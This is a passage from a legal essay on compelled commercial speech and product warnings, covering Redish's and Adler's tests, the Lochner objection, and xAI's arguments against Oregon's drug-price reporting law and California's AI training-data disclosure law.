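Post bases his objection on the kind of speech instead of the kind of speaker. In *Lochner v. New York* and similar early twentieth-century cases, the Supreme Court struck down labor laws in the name of freedom of contract. Contracts consist of words, so if sellers had a right to choose their words, a landlord could attack rent control as a speech restriction. Post argues that the modern Court avoided this problem by protecting commercial speech for the information it gives listeners, not for the seller's freedom. On that theory, a ban on advertising reduces the information the First Amendment is meant to protect, while a required factual disclosure adds to it. His account fits *Zauderer* better than an objection based on corporate personhood does, because the lawyer in that case was a human being with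 a conscience, and the Court still thought his interest in withholding a fact about his services was minimal.

The defenders' best reply is that *Barnette* limits what government may do, whoever the speaker is. Jackson's famous sentence is about what officials may prescribe, and he treated the case as a question of state power, refusing to make it depend on the children's sincerity. If officials may not dictate the answer to a contested question, it should not matter whether they dictate it to a child or to a supermarket chain, and the chain will reach far more people. In *Compelled Commercial Speech and the First Amendment* (2019), Martin Redish, a law professor at Northwestern, develops a version of this argument based on harm to listeners. Judges have also extended *Barnette* to companies. In a 2012 case about picture warnings on cigarette packs, a D.C. Circuit panel wrote that the right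 not to speak protects corporations as well as individuals.

This reply largely answers the objection about conscience, and Post's own theory supports the reply. He believes citizens can accept public opinion as a guide for government only if it reflects views that people actually hold. He therefore accepts that courts should look closely at laws that make speakers, even commercial ones, spread opinions. He relies on *United States v. United Foods* (2001), in which the Supreme Court ruled for a mushroom company that objected to paying for advertisements promoting mushrooms in general. The company's own message was that its mushrooms were better than other brands.

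However, a company that gives up the claim to a conscience loses much of its protection against having to state facts. *Riley* and *Hurley* protect speakers from having to state unwelcome facts because they treat the right as one of personal autonomy, the freedom to choose one's own message. That right is easiest to justify for a speaker with a mind of its own. The democratic reading of *Barnette* can protect a speaker without a mind, but, as Lakier explains, it mainly forbids government to dictate answers to contested questions of value. On that reading, requiring a speaker to state a fact is usually harmless because people can still decide what to make of it.

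The argument therefore depends most on the premise that danger is an opinion. The company needs this premise to bring a warning within *Barnette* on the democratic reading, and to avoid *Zauderer* if the warning is commercial speech. The premise also determines how many laws are at risk. A warning that smoking causes cancer would survive because scientists have settled the question, but a warning that cell phones cause cancer would not.

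### Whether strict scrutiny follows

A judge could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion. Jackson did not apply strict scrutiny in *Barnette*, since the modern test did not yet exist. He wrote that government may restrict freedom of speech only to prevent "grave and immediate danger". The Court used language much closer to today's test in *Wooley*, but that case concerned a private motorist. Courts now usually apply the *Central Hudson* test to contested statements in commercial speech. The companies therefore need one more premise, that the lower protection usually given to commercial speech does not apply when government compels an opinion. *United Foods* gives them some support, but Post considers that decision "notoriously ambiguous" about which test the Court was using.

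Jackson's remarks about business support both sides. He acknowledged that the principle of noninterference had "withered at least as to economic affairs", and Lakier finds it almost impossible to believe that the *Barnette* majority, who supported the New Deal's economic regulation, would have accepted how later courts used the decision. But Jackson also wrote that a rational basis may be enough to justify regulating a public utility, though not restricting speech. A compelled warning is both an economic regulation and an interference with speech, so this distinction does not settle which standard applies.

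Chen mainly worries that if every law compelling a particular statement had to pass strict scrutiny, companies could challenge workplace safety posters, calorie counts, drug package inserts and restaurant hygiene grades. He adds that legislatures often choose disclosure as a milder alternative to direct regulation, so a company that defeats a warning may face a ban or a design rule instead. Amar and Brownstein (2019), in *Towards a More Explicit, Independent, Consistent and Nuanced Compelled Speech Doctrine*, criticize the Court for essentially either applying strict scrutiny to compelled speech or finding that the law does not affect the right at all. With only those choices, a judge who thinks a warning does a company a small injustice must either overprotect the company or ignore its complaint.

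Wright (2020) argues in *The Compelled Commercial Speech Cases* that a typical required message does a business little harm and usually does the public little good. He concludes that, all else being equal, courts could decide these cases just as responsibly by flipping a coin. If he is right, strict scrutiny overrides the legislature's judgment to spare businesses a minor injury, but striking down an ordinary label also does the public little harm. His evidence comes largely from messages about nutrition, diet and health, so it is less relevant to warnings of rare but catastrophic harm. The stakes of such a warning could be high for both sides, because it could save many lives if it is right and ruin a harmless product if it is wrong.

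## What libertarian scholars add, and how far each would go

If government may not make a company state a contested opinion, judges need a way to decide which warnings are contested. *Barnette* and the cases that followed it don't provide one. Martin Redish and Jonathan Adler, two law professors who want stronger protection for commercial speech, have each proposed a method. Neither would apply strict scrutiny to every warning, and they disagree about warnings of risks that haven't yet been proved.

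### Redish's four harms

In *Compelled Commercial Speech and the First Amendment*, Redish begins by asking what is wrong with forcing anyone to speak. He lists four harms:

- Confusion. The public misjudges how many people really hold the government's view.
- Dilution. The speaker's own message loses force. Redish imagines a law that let Martin Luther King Jr. argue for integration but made him begin by praising segregation. He thinks the speech would have persuaded fewer people even if the whole crowd had known about the law.
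- Humiliation. People who must say things they reject may lose the will to defend what they believe.
- Psychological manipulation. People who repeat a view often enough may come to adopt it.

Redish thinks any one of these harms is enough to make compelled speech presumptively unconstitutional. This matters for companies because he concedes that most people would find it a stretch to call a corporation demoralized. Confusion and dilution don't require a speaker with feelings, since both distort what the audience hears. Redish can therefore defend a company's right not to speak without claiming that it has a conscience.

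But dilution is a poor guide to which warnings are bad, because any effective warning weakens a sales pitch. A list of side effects makes a drug advertisement less persuasive because it tells patients what they need to know, and Redish does not object to such lists. He needs further rules to separate them from the warnings he would strike down.

### What government must show, and how a company can still win

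Redish would first require the government to show that people need the information to protect their health or safety, or to avoid being defrauded. He calls these purposes "qualifiers" and believes they cover essentially every legitimate reason for compelling commercial speech. Drug side effects qualify on health grounds, and the sentence missing from Philip Zauderer's advertisement qualifies as fraud prevention. He adds that a threat to health or safety should be "serious, clear, and proximate". A government that can only forecast a harm might fail at this stage.

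If government succeeds, the company can still defeat the requirement by proving one of two "disqualifiers", either that it reasonably disputes the statement's accuracy or that the statement leaves no effective room on the package or advertisement for the company's own message. Redish's example of a possible space problem is the graphic pictures that federal regulators wanted on cigarette packs. He does not say whether the pictures were too large, but he says their accuracy would be irrelevant to that question.

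He borrows the summary judgment standard from civil procedure to tell a reasonable dispute from a convenient one. Summary judgment is a ruling that ends a lawsuit, or part of one, without a trial. One side requests it by arguing that the evidence leaves nothing for a trial to decide. The judge reads the record as favorably as possible to the other side, without weighing the evidence or choosing which witnesses to believe, and grants the request only if no reasonable jury could find for that side.

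Redish would ask the judge in a warning case to imagine that the government had made this request against the company's view of the science. He would uphold the warning if the judge would grant the request, because the company would then have no reasonable dispute, and hold it unconstitutional if the judge would deny the request. The company needs only "some plausible scientific or factual evidence" for its position.

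Redish's test is easier for government to pass than strict scrutiny when the danger is well documented, because it automatically treats health, safety and fraud prevention as compelling interests and has no separate step in which the judge looks for a less restrictive law. When the danger is disputed, his test is harder to pass. Strict scrutiny at least lets a state argue that the possible harm is grave enough to justify the compulsion, but under Redish's test the state loses if the danger is reasonably disputed, however many lives might be at stake.

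### A honey seller and a cigarette maker

Redish gives the example of a man who sells honey and sincerely believes it cures certain illnesses. The government orders him to state in his advertisements that any such claim is false. All four harms are possible because he is a human being. But the government may well have a compelling reason for the order, since a sick person who trusts in honey could put off real treatment.

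The outcome then depends on the seller's evidence. If he has only letters from grateful customers, no reasonable jury could conclude from them that honey cures disease, so the order stands. But if he has a few competent clinical trials in which honey relieved one ailment, a judge would probably deny summary judgment on that ailment, and the government could no longer make him say that every claim about honey is false, even if most doctors remained unconvinced.

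Redish also considers a milder order. The seller advertises that scientific proof exists, and the government makes him add that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not necessarily agree. Redish thinks *Zauderer* at the very least would allow this. The seller could hardly dispute the added sentence, because it describes the agency's view and not the effects of honey. Yet Redish writes elsewhere that government may not use a private speaker as a "conduit" for its side of a scientific dispute, and the FDA disclaimer comes close to that. He does not reconcile the two passages, but one could do so on the ground that the honey seller invited the correction by claiming proof. On that reading, an attributed warning is safe when it answers a company's claim, and more doubtful when the company has made none.

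Redish would allow the same disclaimer even if the seller made his claim in a book or newspaper column that reached the same readers and posed the same danger, because he believes that commercial and noncommercial speech deserve equal protection. Courts today would be very unlikely to let government add a disclaimer to a newspaper column, so his theory, though meant to protect sellers, would let officials compel more speech from authors than they can now.

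The result changes when scientists agree, as they do that smoking causes lung cancer. The danger is serious, and smokers need to know about it. To dispute a required warning that says so, a cigarette maker would have to find a scientist willing to deny the link and persuade the judge that the testimony rested on reliable methods. No reasonable jury could side with the company against decades of consistent studies. The warning would stand as long as it left enough room on the pack for the brand. It would still dilute the company's message, but Redish does not let a seller withhold an undisputed danger to prevent that.

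### Adler on the "right to know"

*Compelled Commercial Speech and the Consumer "Right to Know"* (2016), by Jonathan Adler of Case Western Reserve University, is mainly about labels that satisfy curiosity. It opens with a salmon genetically engineered to grow faster. The FDA found "no biologically relevant difference" between it and other farmed Atlantic salmon, but some shoppers still wanted a label. Adler accepts that their wish is real but denies that it amounts to the "substantial interest" that government needs under the *Central Hudson* test.

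He compares two shoppers. A diabetic who eats more sugar than she realized may fall ill whether or not she ever finds out. A vegetarian who unknowingly eats an animal product suffers only if somebody tells her. Government may require a label to protect the diabetic, because she faces what Adler calls unwitting harm. It may not require one for the vegetarian, because courts do not regulate speech to keep listeners from being upset. He gives four reasons why a general "right to know" cannot justify compelled speech:

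1. It has no limit. Buyers of a chicken breast may want to know whether the producer injected it with salt water, caged the bird, treated its workers well or donated to a politician. Any label law proves that somebody wanted the information, so every such law would pass.
2. It is not neutral. By selecting one fact out of thousands, government tells shoppers that this fact ought to matter to them.
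3. It can stigmatize a harmless product. Adler imagines organic vegetables with the label "Produced with Animal Feces", which could be literally true.
4. It distorts political debate. Activists organized boycotts of Domino's because its founder supported anti-abortion groups. They had every right to do so, but a law that made companies print such facts on their products would draft the companies into the campaign.

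Adler finds support in the case about Vermont's milk labels. The FDA had concluded that treating cows with the hormone did not change the milk, and Vermont did not claim a health risk. The appeals court wrote that if curiosity were enough to justify a label, there would be "no end to the information" that states could demand.

Adler's four reasons are persuasive against labels about ethics or politics, but they do little to help a company that objects to a safety warning. A real health risk limits what government can make companies disclose, which consumer curiosity does not, and it explains why government chose one fact over others. Adler agrees, and he regards allergy labels, nutrition panels and most existing federal disclosures as constitutional.

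Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor who debated Adler in 2019, doubts that he can separate health from values so neatly. In her notes on the debate, *Panel II at the Abrams Institute's conference*, she objects that a government that lets shoppers demand calorie counts but not information about labor conditions has already decided what they should care about. Where the boundary falls also depends on the evidence. She points out that the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, considered the same milk hormone and relied on research the FDA had not accepted, which suggested that the milk might be different.

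### Labels for risks that nobody has proved

Adler is more willing than Redish to let government act before the science is settled. His example is nanotechnology, which uses materials of 100 nanometers or less. At that size, a normally inert substance can become highly reactive, so nanoscale silver does not behave like ordinary silver. Some of these materials may be dangerous, and the risks of others are still unknown. Adler writes that a "precautionary" label may be justified if scientific evidence gives reason to anticipate a type of risk, even if nobody has established that risk yet. He adds that a label naming particular particles would be easier to defend than a generic one.

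Redish would reject a warning that nanoscale silver harms health, because the manufacturer could easily produce plausible evidence against that claim. A label that said only "contains nanoscale silver" would pass his accuracy rule because it states a fact about the ingredients, but it might still fail his requirement of a clear and proximate threat. Adler does not say whether his precautionary reasoning would also support an explicit warning of harm, so his example gives clearer support for disclosing the source of a suspected risk than for calling the product risky.

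In the debate with Tushnet, Adler also criticized the phrase "factual and uncontroversial" from *Zauderer*. He said "uncontroversial" has too many meanings to be useful, and he would rather ask whether government has a substantial interest and a less burdensome way to serve it. He proposed what he called a candor rule, which would require officials who want a label to state openly what harm they expect. He believes an agency that has to stake its reputation on a health claim is less likely to impose a label as a favor to some industry.

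Adler raises the same worry in *Persistent Threats to Commercial Speech* (2016), where he warns of rent-seeking, the use of government power to gain an economic advantage. Established companies can often bear the cost of a regulation more easily than their rivals, and a mandatory label may make a competitor's product look inferior.

Adler conceded that the candor rule might restrain legislatures less than expert agencies, and Vermont's history suggests he was right. The state lost the milk case partly because it had not claimed a health risk. When its legislature required labels on genetically engineered food in 2014, it declared that such food might endanger health and cited an alleged lack of scientific consensus. Adler does not settle how closely courts should examine such declarations, but if they don't examine them at all, legislators can satisfy the rule by adding a sentence to the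 bill.

### Whether markets supply the information

Adler also argues that shoppers need fewer mandatory labels than they might think. Companies advertise whatever makes their products attractive, and customers grow suspicious of those that stay silent. Economists call this process "unfolding". Suppose five brands of bread contain different amounts of salt. The least salty brand advertises this, and shoppers assume that the other four are about equally salty. The second-least salty brand then gains by revealing that it has less salt than shoppers assume. The third and fourth brands disclose for the same reason, and shoppers can guess that the one brand still silent is the saltiest.

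In a shorter version of the article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Adler cites kosher food. Only a small share of shoppers must eat it for religious reasons, yet many large companies submit their products to rabbinical inspectors so they can use a kosher label. Shoppers who want to avoid genetically engineered ingredients can likewise look for the word "organic", because federal rules ban these ingredients from organic food.

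Unfolding works when shoppers know which question to ask and at least one company profits from answering it. Neither condition holds for an unfamiliar danger that every brand shares, because shoppers don't know to ask about it and no company gains by being the first to announce that the whole product category may be harmful. Adler accepts that markets leave some people uninformed, and he says protecting them from harm satisfies *Central Hudson* even where many companies already disclose voluntarily. His economic argument is therefore much stronger against labels for genetically engineered food than against danger warnings.

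### How much other libertarian writers ask for

Of these scholars, Eugene Volokh asks for the least change in the law. In a post on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, titled *New Article on Compelled Speech, Forthcoming in the Texas Law Review*, he wrote that he was trying to explain the existing precedents, not to invent new rules. His article, *The Law of Compelled Speech*, sorts cases by what the compulsion does. When government forces words into a newspaper, a parade or a fundraising appeal, it changes the speaker's own work, and Volokh considers this presumptively unconstitutional even when the words state facts. A law that makes people reveal facts in a separate statement "may well be largely permissible". He treats commercial advertising as an exception with its own rules. Under his account, a company has a stronger objection to having to insert a sentence in its own publication than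 to having to report test results separately.

Volokh also shows that businesses claimed a right to silence long before *Barnette*. In an 1894 case involving a railroad, Georgia's highest court struck down a law that made employers give dismissed workers a letter explaining why. The court declared that freedom of speech includes "the correlative liberty of silence". Courts in Kansas and Texas later agreed, while Missouri's did not. This history weakens the suggestion that judges invented a corporate right to silence by stretching *Barnette*, a case about schoolchildren, although it has little bearing on product warnings.

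Adler comes next. He would apply *Central Hudson* to any statement that a company must make to customers, but he is more lenient about reports to regulators. He writes that disclosure to the government is not compelled commercial speech and generally falls outside the First Amendment. If officials then publish the information, he writes, the speech is theirs. The Ninth Circuit took a stricter view in 2024 when it ruled against California's requirement for confidential reports on risks to children.

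The Washington Legal Foundation wants the Supreme Court either to limit *Zauderer* to deceptive advertising or to overrule it. Under existing law, either change would subject most health warnings to the stricter *Central Hudson* test, where Adler already puts them. But in a brief filed in August in a case against the attorney general of Texas, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) defines controversy broadly, arguing that a government-required statement is controversial if it is meant to "countermand" the sale the company is proposing. Almost every effective warning fits that definition, including the statement that smoking causes cancer. Redish avoids this result because he would have judges examine whether the statement is true, not whether it discourages buyers.

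The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, makes a narrower complaint in *IJ Defends Small Business Owners Against Government-Compelled Speech* (2019). It told the Supreme Court that Berkeley's cell phone notice forced small businesses to mislead their customers. A judge who agreed could strike the notice down without raising the standard for other warnings, because even *Zauderer* does not let the government require misleading statements.

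The broadest request came from Shapiro, Brown and colleagues at Cato and two other groups. Their 2018 *Brief of the Cato Institute, Competitive Enterprise Institute, and Cause of Action*, about the same notice, urged the Supreme Court to apply strict scrutiny to content-based speech mandates. It relied on *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), in which the Court struck down a town's rules for outdoor signs and held that any law that regulates speech by content on its face must pass strict scrutiny. If *Reed* governed commercial speech, a law requiring the word "peanuts" on a candy wrapper would face strict scrutiny just as a warning law would, because both dictate content, and little would remain of *Central Hudson* or *Zauderer*. The brief acknowledges that the Court has not yet worked out how the cases fit together.

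Shapiro and colleagues also quote Adler, who wrote that some disclosures force companies to send "value-laden messages about inherently political questions". They apply his words to warning laws in general, but he was writing about disclosures of facts such as whether a product's makers belong to a union. Their brief uses the quotation to support extra scrutiny, which Adler considered for political disclosures later in the same discussion and thought unnecessary. He decided that requiring a substantial interest was a "cleaner and easier approach".

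Cato's later filings put more weight on *Zauderer* itself. After the Fifth Circuit upheld new picture warnings on cigarettes, Cato filed a brief asking the Supreme Court to hear the tobacco company's appeal. Cato stressed that a required disclosure fails even *Zauderer*'s lenient test if it is unjustified or too burdensome (Cato Institute, *RJ Reynolds Tobacco Company v. FDA*, 2024).

### The *Lochner* objection

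Robert Post worries that a seller's right to choose words could become a right to escape economic regulation, and this worry applies to all of these proposals. Redish cites the legal scholar Amanda Shanor, author of *The New Lochner* (2016), as another source of the argument. Tushnet argues that the reasons judges give for protecting companies from compelled speech would work equally well against a minimum wage. She would uphold disclosure rules for dealings between buyers and sellers if the rules have any rational basis.

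Redish calls the argument "complete nonsense". He says *Lochner* wrongly protected commercial conduct, while he is defending only commercial speech. A person may advocate the violent overthrow of the government, for example, but may not attempt it. Selling requires words, but so does robbing a bank, and nobody thinks the First Amendment protects bank robbery. He adds that his critics would fully protect the magazine *Consumer Reports* when it evaluates a product, along with many other speakers who stand to profit from being believed, so he sees no principled reason to protect a seller less.

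His distinction answers the claim about the minimum wage, because an employer who pays a wage is not expressing a view. A court can therefore strike down a warning label without endangering wage laws. The distinction works less well for disclosures that are part of a transaction, such as the interest rate on a loan. Those disclosures tell the customer what he is buying, so a rule about the words is hard to separate from a rule about the sale. The comparison with *Consumer Reports* also overlooks that a buyer often depends on the seller for facts that only the manufacturer has, while the magazine's readers do not depend on it for such facts.

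*Lochner* resembles Redish's proposal in another way that his reply does not address. In that 1905 case, the Supreme Court struck down New York's limit on bakers' working hours, partly because the majority doubted that the work was especially unhealthy. Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting, reviewed evidence that long hours in bakeries did damage health and argued that the legislature should decide a question open to honest disagreement. Redish would reverse that presumption for compelled speech, so that honest disagreement defeats the law. He can reply that the Constitution mentions freedom of speech but not bakers' hours. That is a good reason for judges to examine the evidence more closely, but it does not explain why the legislature should be overruled whenever the evidence is inconclusive.

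This criticism applies less to Adler's version than to the 2018 Cato brief. Adler applies *Central Hudson*, which lets government win when the scientific question is close. Under the brief's reading of *Reed*, a judge would presume that even an ordinary ingredient label is unconstitutional.

### Whether an industry could manufacture doubt

Redish's summary judgment test also gives companies a reason to pay for disagreement. A manufacturer that expects a warning law can hire researchers, fund studies designed to find no risk, and present the results as a reasonable dispute. Even if the researchers don't convince their colleagues, they only have to be credible enough for a judge to let a jury hear them.

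A judge applying Redish's test in the late 1950s could easily have found a reasonable dispute over whether smoking causes lung cancer, and blocked a correct warning. Several large studies had already linked the two, but the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that a shared genetic cause might explain both. Fisher was one of the founders of modern statistics and also a paid consultant to tobacco manufacturers.

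Redish anticipates part of this objection. He says that a company denying the science must have a basis in plausible theory or fact, so his rule is not a "get out of jail free" card. He admits that judges will have to immerse themselves in scientific disputes. But he sees only two alternatives, both of which he considers worse: courts could accept whatever government wants a company to say, or they could let companies veto any statement they dislike. If a court strikes down a warning, he adds, government can still publicize its own view.

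This reply deals with empty denials but not with funded research, which can be competent enough to pass his test. Judges can exclude expert testimony that rests on unreliable methods, but they do not exclude a sound study merely because the defendant paid for it or because most of the field disagrees.

Redish also overlooks options between deference and a veto. A judge could ask which side has the better evidence, as courts do in most civil trials. Courts could also give more weight to the findings of an expert agency than to those of a city council. According to Tushnet's notes, Adler drew a similar distinction and pointed out that the Supreme Court has told judges to be especially deferential when an agency decides a scientific question.

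A more serious problem is that Redish uses summary judgment for something it was not designed to do. In an ordinary lawsuit, a judge who denies summary judgment decides only that the case should go to trial. The jury then hears all the evidence and may well reject the company's view. Redish's scheme has no trial, so the company wins as soon as it shows that one would be justified. In a product liability case, an injured customer could use the same evidence to persuade a jury that the company should have warned of the danger. The company would then owe damages for omitting a warning that the legislature had no power to require. Tushnet made a related argument in 2019, that if judges cannot determine scientific truth well enough to uphold a warning, they should not be deciding product liability cases either.

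She also thinks regulators should be able to act on probabilities. If previous drugs in a class have caused a safety problem, regulators can reasonably expect the next one to cause it too. Redish's rule leaves some room for this, because a company has to dispute the accuracy of the particular statement. Funded research may create a reasonable dispute about "this drug damages the liver", but it is much less likely to create one about "three earlier drugs of this type damaged the liver in some patients". A legislature could therefore get around manufactured doubt by describing the evidence and leaving out the conclusion, although customers would then have to work out how worried to be.

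Just as companies can manufacture doubt about a danger, officials can exaggerate one to please voters or protect a local industry. A judge applying Redish's test would stop such a warning, while a judge who simply deferred to the legislature would let it through. Redish is right that courts should examine the science. But because he requires so little evidence from the company, the test that protects consumers from false alarms also delays warnings about real dangers. The delay is longest for new hazards, because competent scientists have had the least time to agree about them.

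## Whether a public safety disclosure is commercial speech at all

Redish's and Adler's methods both require a judge to look at the evidence that a product is dangerous. A company can avoid this by persuading the judge that the required statement is not commercial speech. Neither *Zauderer* nor *Central Hudson* then applies, and the law must pass strict scrutiny even if the statement is entirely true. The argument seems to suit safety reports, which a company typically posts on its website because the law requires it rather than to sell anything.

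*Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) gives a full recent version of this argument. xAI filed it in March to support the drug makers challenging Oregon's price-reporting law in the Supreme Court.

### Why a company raised the price of a drug

The Ninth Circuit decided the drug makers' case under the name *Stolfi*. It is now *PhRMA v. O'Day*, after the Oregon official who currently enforces the law. Oregon requires manufacturers to report figures and also, as Morgan points out, to give a narrative account of "all major financial and nonfinancial factors" behind the decision to raise a price and the size of the increase.

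Judge Lucy Koh, who wrote the Ninth Circuit majority opinion in August 2025, had to decide whether drug companies' reports to the state were commercial speech. Courts developed the usual definition of commercial speech for advertisements, which companies choose to publish. Koh considered that definition "inapt" for mandatory reports, because they rarely propose a sale to anyone. She asked instead whether the reports gave actual or potential drug buyers information about their purchases. She held that they did, because they "communicate product-specific economic information" about drugs on the market.

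The law then had to satisfy only the *Central Hudson* test. Oregon wanted to narrow the gap between what manufacturers know and what buyers know, and to give buyers more leverage in negotiations. It had no studies showing that such laws lower prices, but the majority thought common sense supported the state.

Judge Bea's dissent is most persuasive on the manufacturers' reasons for their prices. A drug's price is plainly a term of the sale. A buyer may want to know why the company chose that price, but can understand the offer without knowing. Still, the Ninth Circuit is not alone. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports California in xAI's own lawsuit, cites a 2023 Fifth Circuit decision on a federal rule that made companies explain why they were buying back their own stock. The Fifth Circuit, which is not known for favoring regulators, rejected the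 free speech challenge under *Zauderer*.

### From a right to silence to strict scrutiny

xAI's brief reaches strict scrutiny in five steps:

1. Under *Riley* and *Hurley*, companies have a right to stay silent about facts as well as opinions.
2. Strict scrutiny is therefore the default.
3. The more lenient tests apply only to commercial speech, which "does no more than propose a commercial transaction". Speech does not become commercial because it mentions a product or because the speaker hopes to profit.
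4. Even within commercial speech, *Zauderer* covers only statements that correct misleading advertising.
5. *Central Hudson* cannot fill the gap, because the Supreme Court has used it to judge limits on commercial speech and never to judge compelled speech.

The third step leaves out the word "usually." xAI takes its definition of commercial speech from *United Foods*, the mushroom case, but as Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology notes, the justices wrote there that commercial speech is "usually defined" that way. "Usually" allows for other kinds of commercial speech, though a judge can't tell from that word which ones qualify.

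xAI has also told the Ninth Circuit that its own disclosures can't be commercial because it has no economic motive to make them. The nonprofit replies that a drug maker has no economic motive to reveal harmful interactions either, and a food company has none to advertise saturated fat. If a company's reluctance were enough to make a disclosure noncommercial, legislatures could use the lenient tests only for information that sellers were already willing to provide.

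The brief's objection to the breadth of Koh's definition is stronger. If information is commercial whenever it could affect a purchase, a state could make Hermès disclose how it decides who may buy a Birkin bag, Apple disclose whether its suppliers obey labor laws, and Goldman Sachs disclose how many hours its junior bankers work, since shoppers might want to know any of these things. xAI adds that the reasoning is circular, because the information's usefulness to buyers both makes it commercial speech, which lowers the standard, and supplies the substantial interest that the state needs to meet the lower standard.

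Koh's opinion does not fully answer this. Her words "product-specific" and "economic" would probably exclude the bankers' hours but might not exclude much about a handbag. The Ninth Circuit set a firmer limit a year earlier, in the *X Corp.* case about platforms' definitions of hate speech. Goldman (2024) recounts in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* that the judges held that a company's beliefs do not become commercial speech just because it wrote them into a policy.

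The fifth step would change the law most, since it removes the intermediate test that courts now use for contested warnings. xAI quotes a 2003 Sixth Circuit decision about advertising fees that pork producers had to pay. The Supreme Court later vacated that decision on other grounds. xAI also expects that the Ninth Circuit would have applied strict scrutiny if Oregon had forbidden drug makers to explain their prices to the public, and it sees no reason to protect silence less than speech.

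For advertising, *Zauderer* provides a reason to treat compelled speech differently from compelled silence, because disclosures inform buyers. xAI cites *Riley* for treating the two equally, but *Riley* limits that equality to "fully protected expression". The thought experiment therefore works only if xAI has already shown that the price reports aren't commercial speech.

### Misleading advertisements and labels on meat

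The fourth step, the claim that *Zauderer* covers only corrections of misleading advertising, has better support in the Supreme Court's decisions. The only state interest the Court discussed in *Zauderer* was preventing deception. When the Court applied the test again in *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010), the required statement corrected "inherently misleading" advertisements by debt-relief firms. In *United Foods*, the Court declined to apply *Zauderer* because the mushroom fees were not necessary to keep advertisements from misleading consumers.

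xAI overstates one source, however. It writes that the Court "emphatically and, one may infer, intentionally" confined *Zauderer* to correcting misleading advertising. The quoted words come from Judge Randolph's opinion in the conflict minerals case, and he was describing a limit to advertising in general. He could not have limited the test to deception, because a year earlier the full D.C. Circuit had rejected that limit in *American Meat Institute v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2014), and its decision bound him.

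The meat companies in that case argued that country-of-origin labels did not correct any deception, so the government had to satisfy *Central Hudson*. Judge Stephen Williams, writing for the majority, disagreed. He thought a seller's interest in withholding a plain fact is minimal, whatever the government's reason for requiring its disclosure. The government still needed a good reason, and Williams found one in the combination of the long history of origin labels, shoppers' demonstrated interest in them, and their value during an outbreak of food poisoning.

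Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court and now a Supreme Court justice, agreed that the label was constitutional but wrote separately. He thought the government could not justify a disclosure by citing an interest in informing consumers, since every disclosure does that. He warned that this "circular formulation" would make the constitutional test meaningless, and repeated the warning from the Vermont milk case that there would be no end to what states could demand. He voted to uphold the meat label because the government has traditionally tried to help American farmers and manufacturers compete with foreign ones.

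xAI quotes both of Kavanaugh's warnings. They support its complaint that Oregon's interest was thin, but they do little for its claim that product disclosures are not commercial speech, which was not the point on which he parted from the majority. They also leave more room for safety disclosures than for price reports. A state that wants to prevent injuries has a reason beyond satisfying curiosity.

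The Ninth Circuit adopted the broader reading of *Zauderer* in 2019, when it upheld Berkeley's cell phone notice, and several other appeals courts agree. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that the Supreme Court has now used the broader reading. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the justices cited *Zauderer* as the test for laws that require social media platforms to explain their decisions to remove posts, without asking whether the platforms had deceived anyone. This is modest evidence, because the Court sent the cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether any of the disclosure requirements were valid.

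xAI concedes in a footnote that health and safety warnings "may also fall within the scope of *Zauderer*" because of their "historical pedigree". The Supreme Court said in *NIFLA* that it was not questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible". Without this exception, the deception-only reading of *Zauderer* would expose many ordinary warnings to strict scrutiny.

A notice about AI has no long history of its own, so the concession can cover it only if the history that counts is the general practice of warning people about dangerous products. The Fourth Circuit took that view in 2024, when it upheld a Maryland county's requirement that gun shops hand out pamphlets on suicide prevention and conflict resolution. The pamphlets were new, but the judges treated them as a kind of safety warning that courts had long allowed.

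The Supreme Court may settle some of these questions in *O'Day*. The docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, Petitioner v. Sean O'Day* (2026) shows that the drug makers asked for review on February 20 and that Oregon at first chose not to respond. On March 30, four days after xAI filed its brief, the Court asked Oregon for a response. In the last reported step, on June 22, the Court asked for the federal government's views. Morgan writes that the Court issues about a dozen such invitations a term and eventually takes roughly 70% to 75% of the cases.

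If the justices take this case, they could rule for the drug makers without accepting all of xAI's argument, by holding only that a company's explanation of its pricing strategy is not commercial speech. A decision that limited *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deception would affect many more laws. Even then, most product warnings would face strict scrutiny only if the justices also accepted xAI's third or fifth step.

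### California's questions about training data

xAI has a direct stake in the Oregon case because the judge in its own lawsuit, Jesus Bernal, relied on Koh's definition. California's law on training data, Assembly Bill 2013, asks developers to cover twelve topics, which Reason's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces. They include who supplied or owns the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, whether copyright covers any of the material, whether the developer bought or licensed it, whether it includes personal information, when the developer collected it, and whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data made by a computer.

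xAI objected that the state was really trying to influence what its models say. It quoted a complaint about "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal traced the phrase to the California Labor Federation, a union group that had supported the bill, and found nothing like it in the law or in any legislator's statements. He gave the example of someone who wants to know whether a model trained on certain medical data before relying on its answers. There is nothing political about that, he wrote. Other people might use the summaries to avoid models whose training data they considered politically biased, but he saw this as only one of many ways to compare products.

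Bernal preferred *Central Hudson* to *Zauderer* because the law had so little to do with misleading advertising, a reason that is harder to defend. The Ninth Circuit's cell phone decision, which binds him, had already applied *Zauderer* to a notice that corrected no deception. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's appeal brief asks the Ninth Circuit to use *Zauderer*'s lenient test for that reason. According to Bernal's ruling, xAI itself argued before him that *Zauderer* applied, but in the Supreme Court it argues that the test covers only misleading advertising.

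In his *Central Hudson* analysis, Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no customer could use the summaries. But he allowed that evidence might show they are of little use for important decisions.

On appeal, xAI argued that the Oregon case was different because Oregon's manufacturers report to an agency, whereas California makes AI developers address the public themselves. The difference is small, because Oregon puts most of the reports online. xAI also compared California's law to the one in *X Corp.* The nonprofit replies that a list of data sources takes no position on a divisive subject, and that developers write the summaries in their own words and can add whatever context they like.

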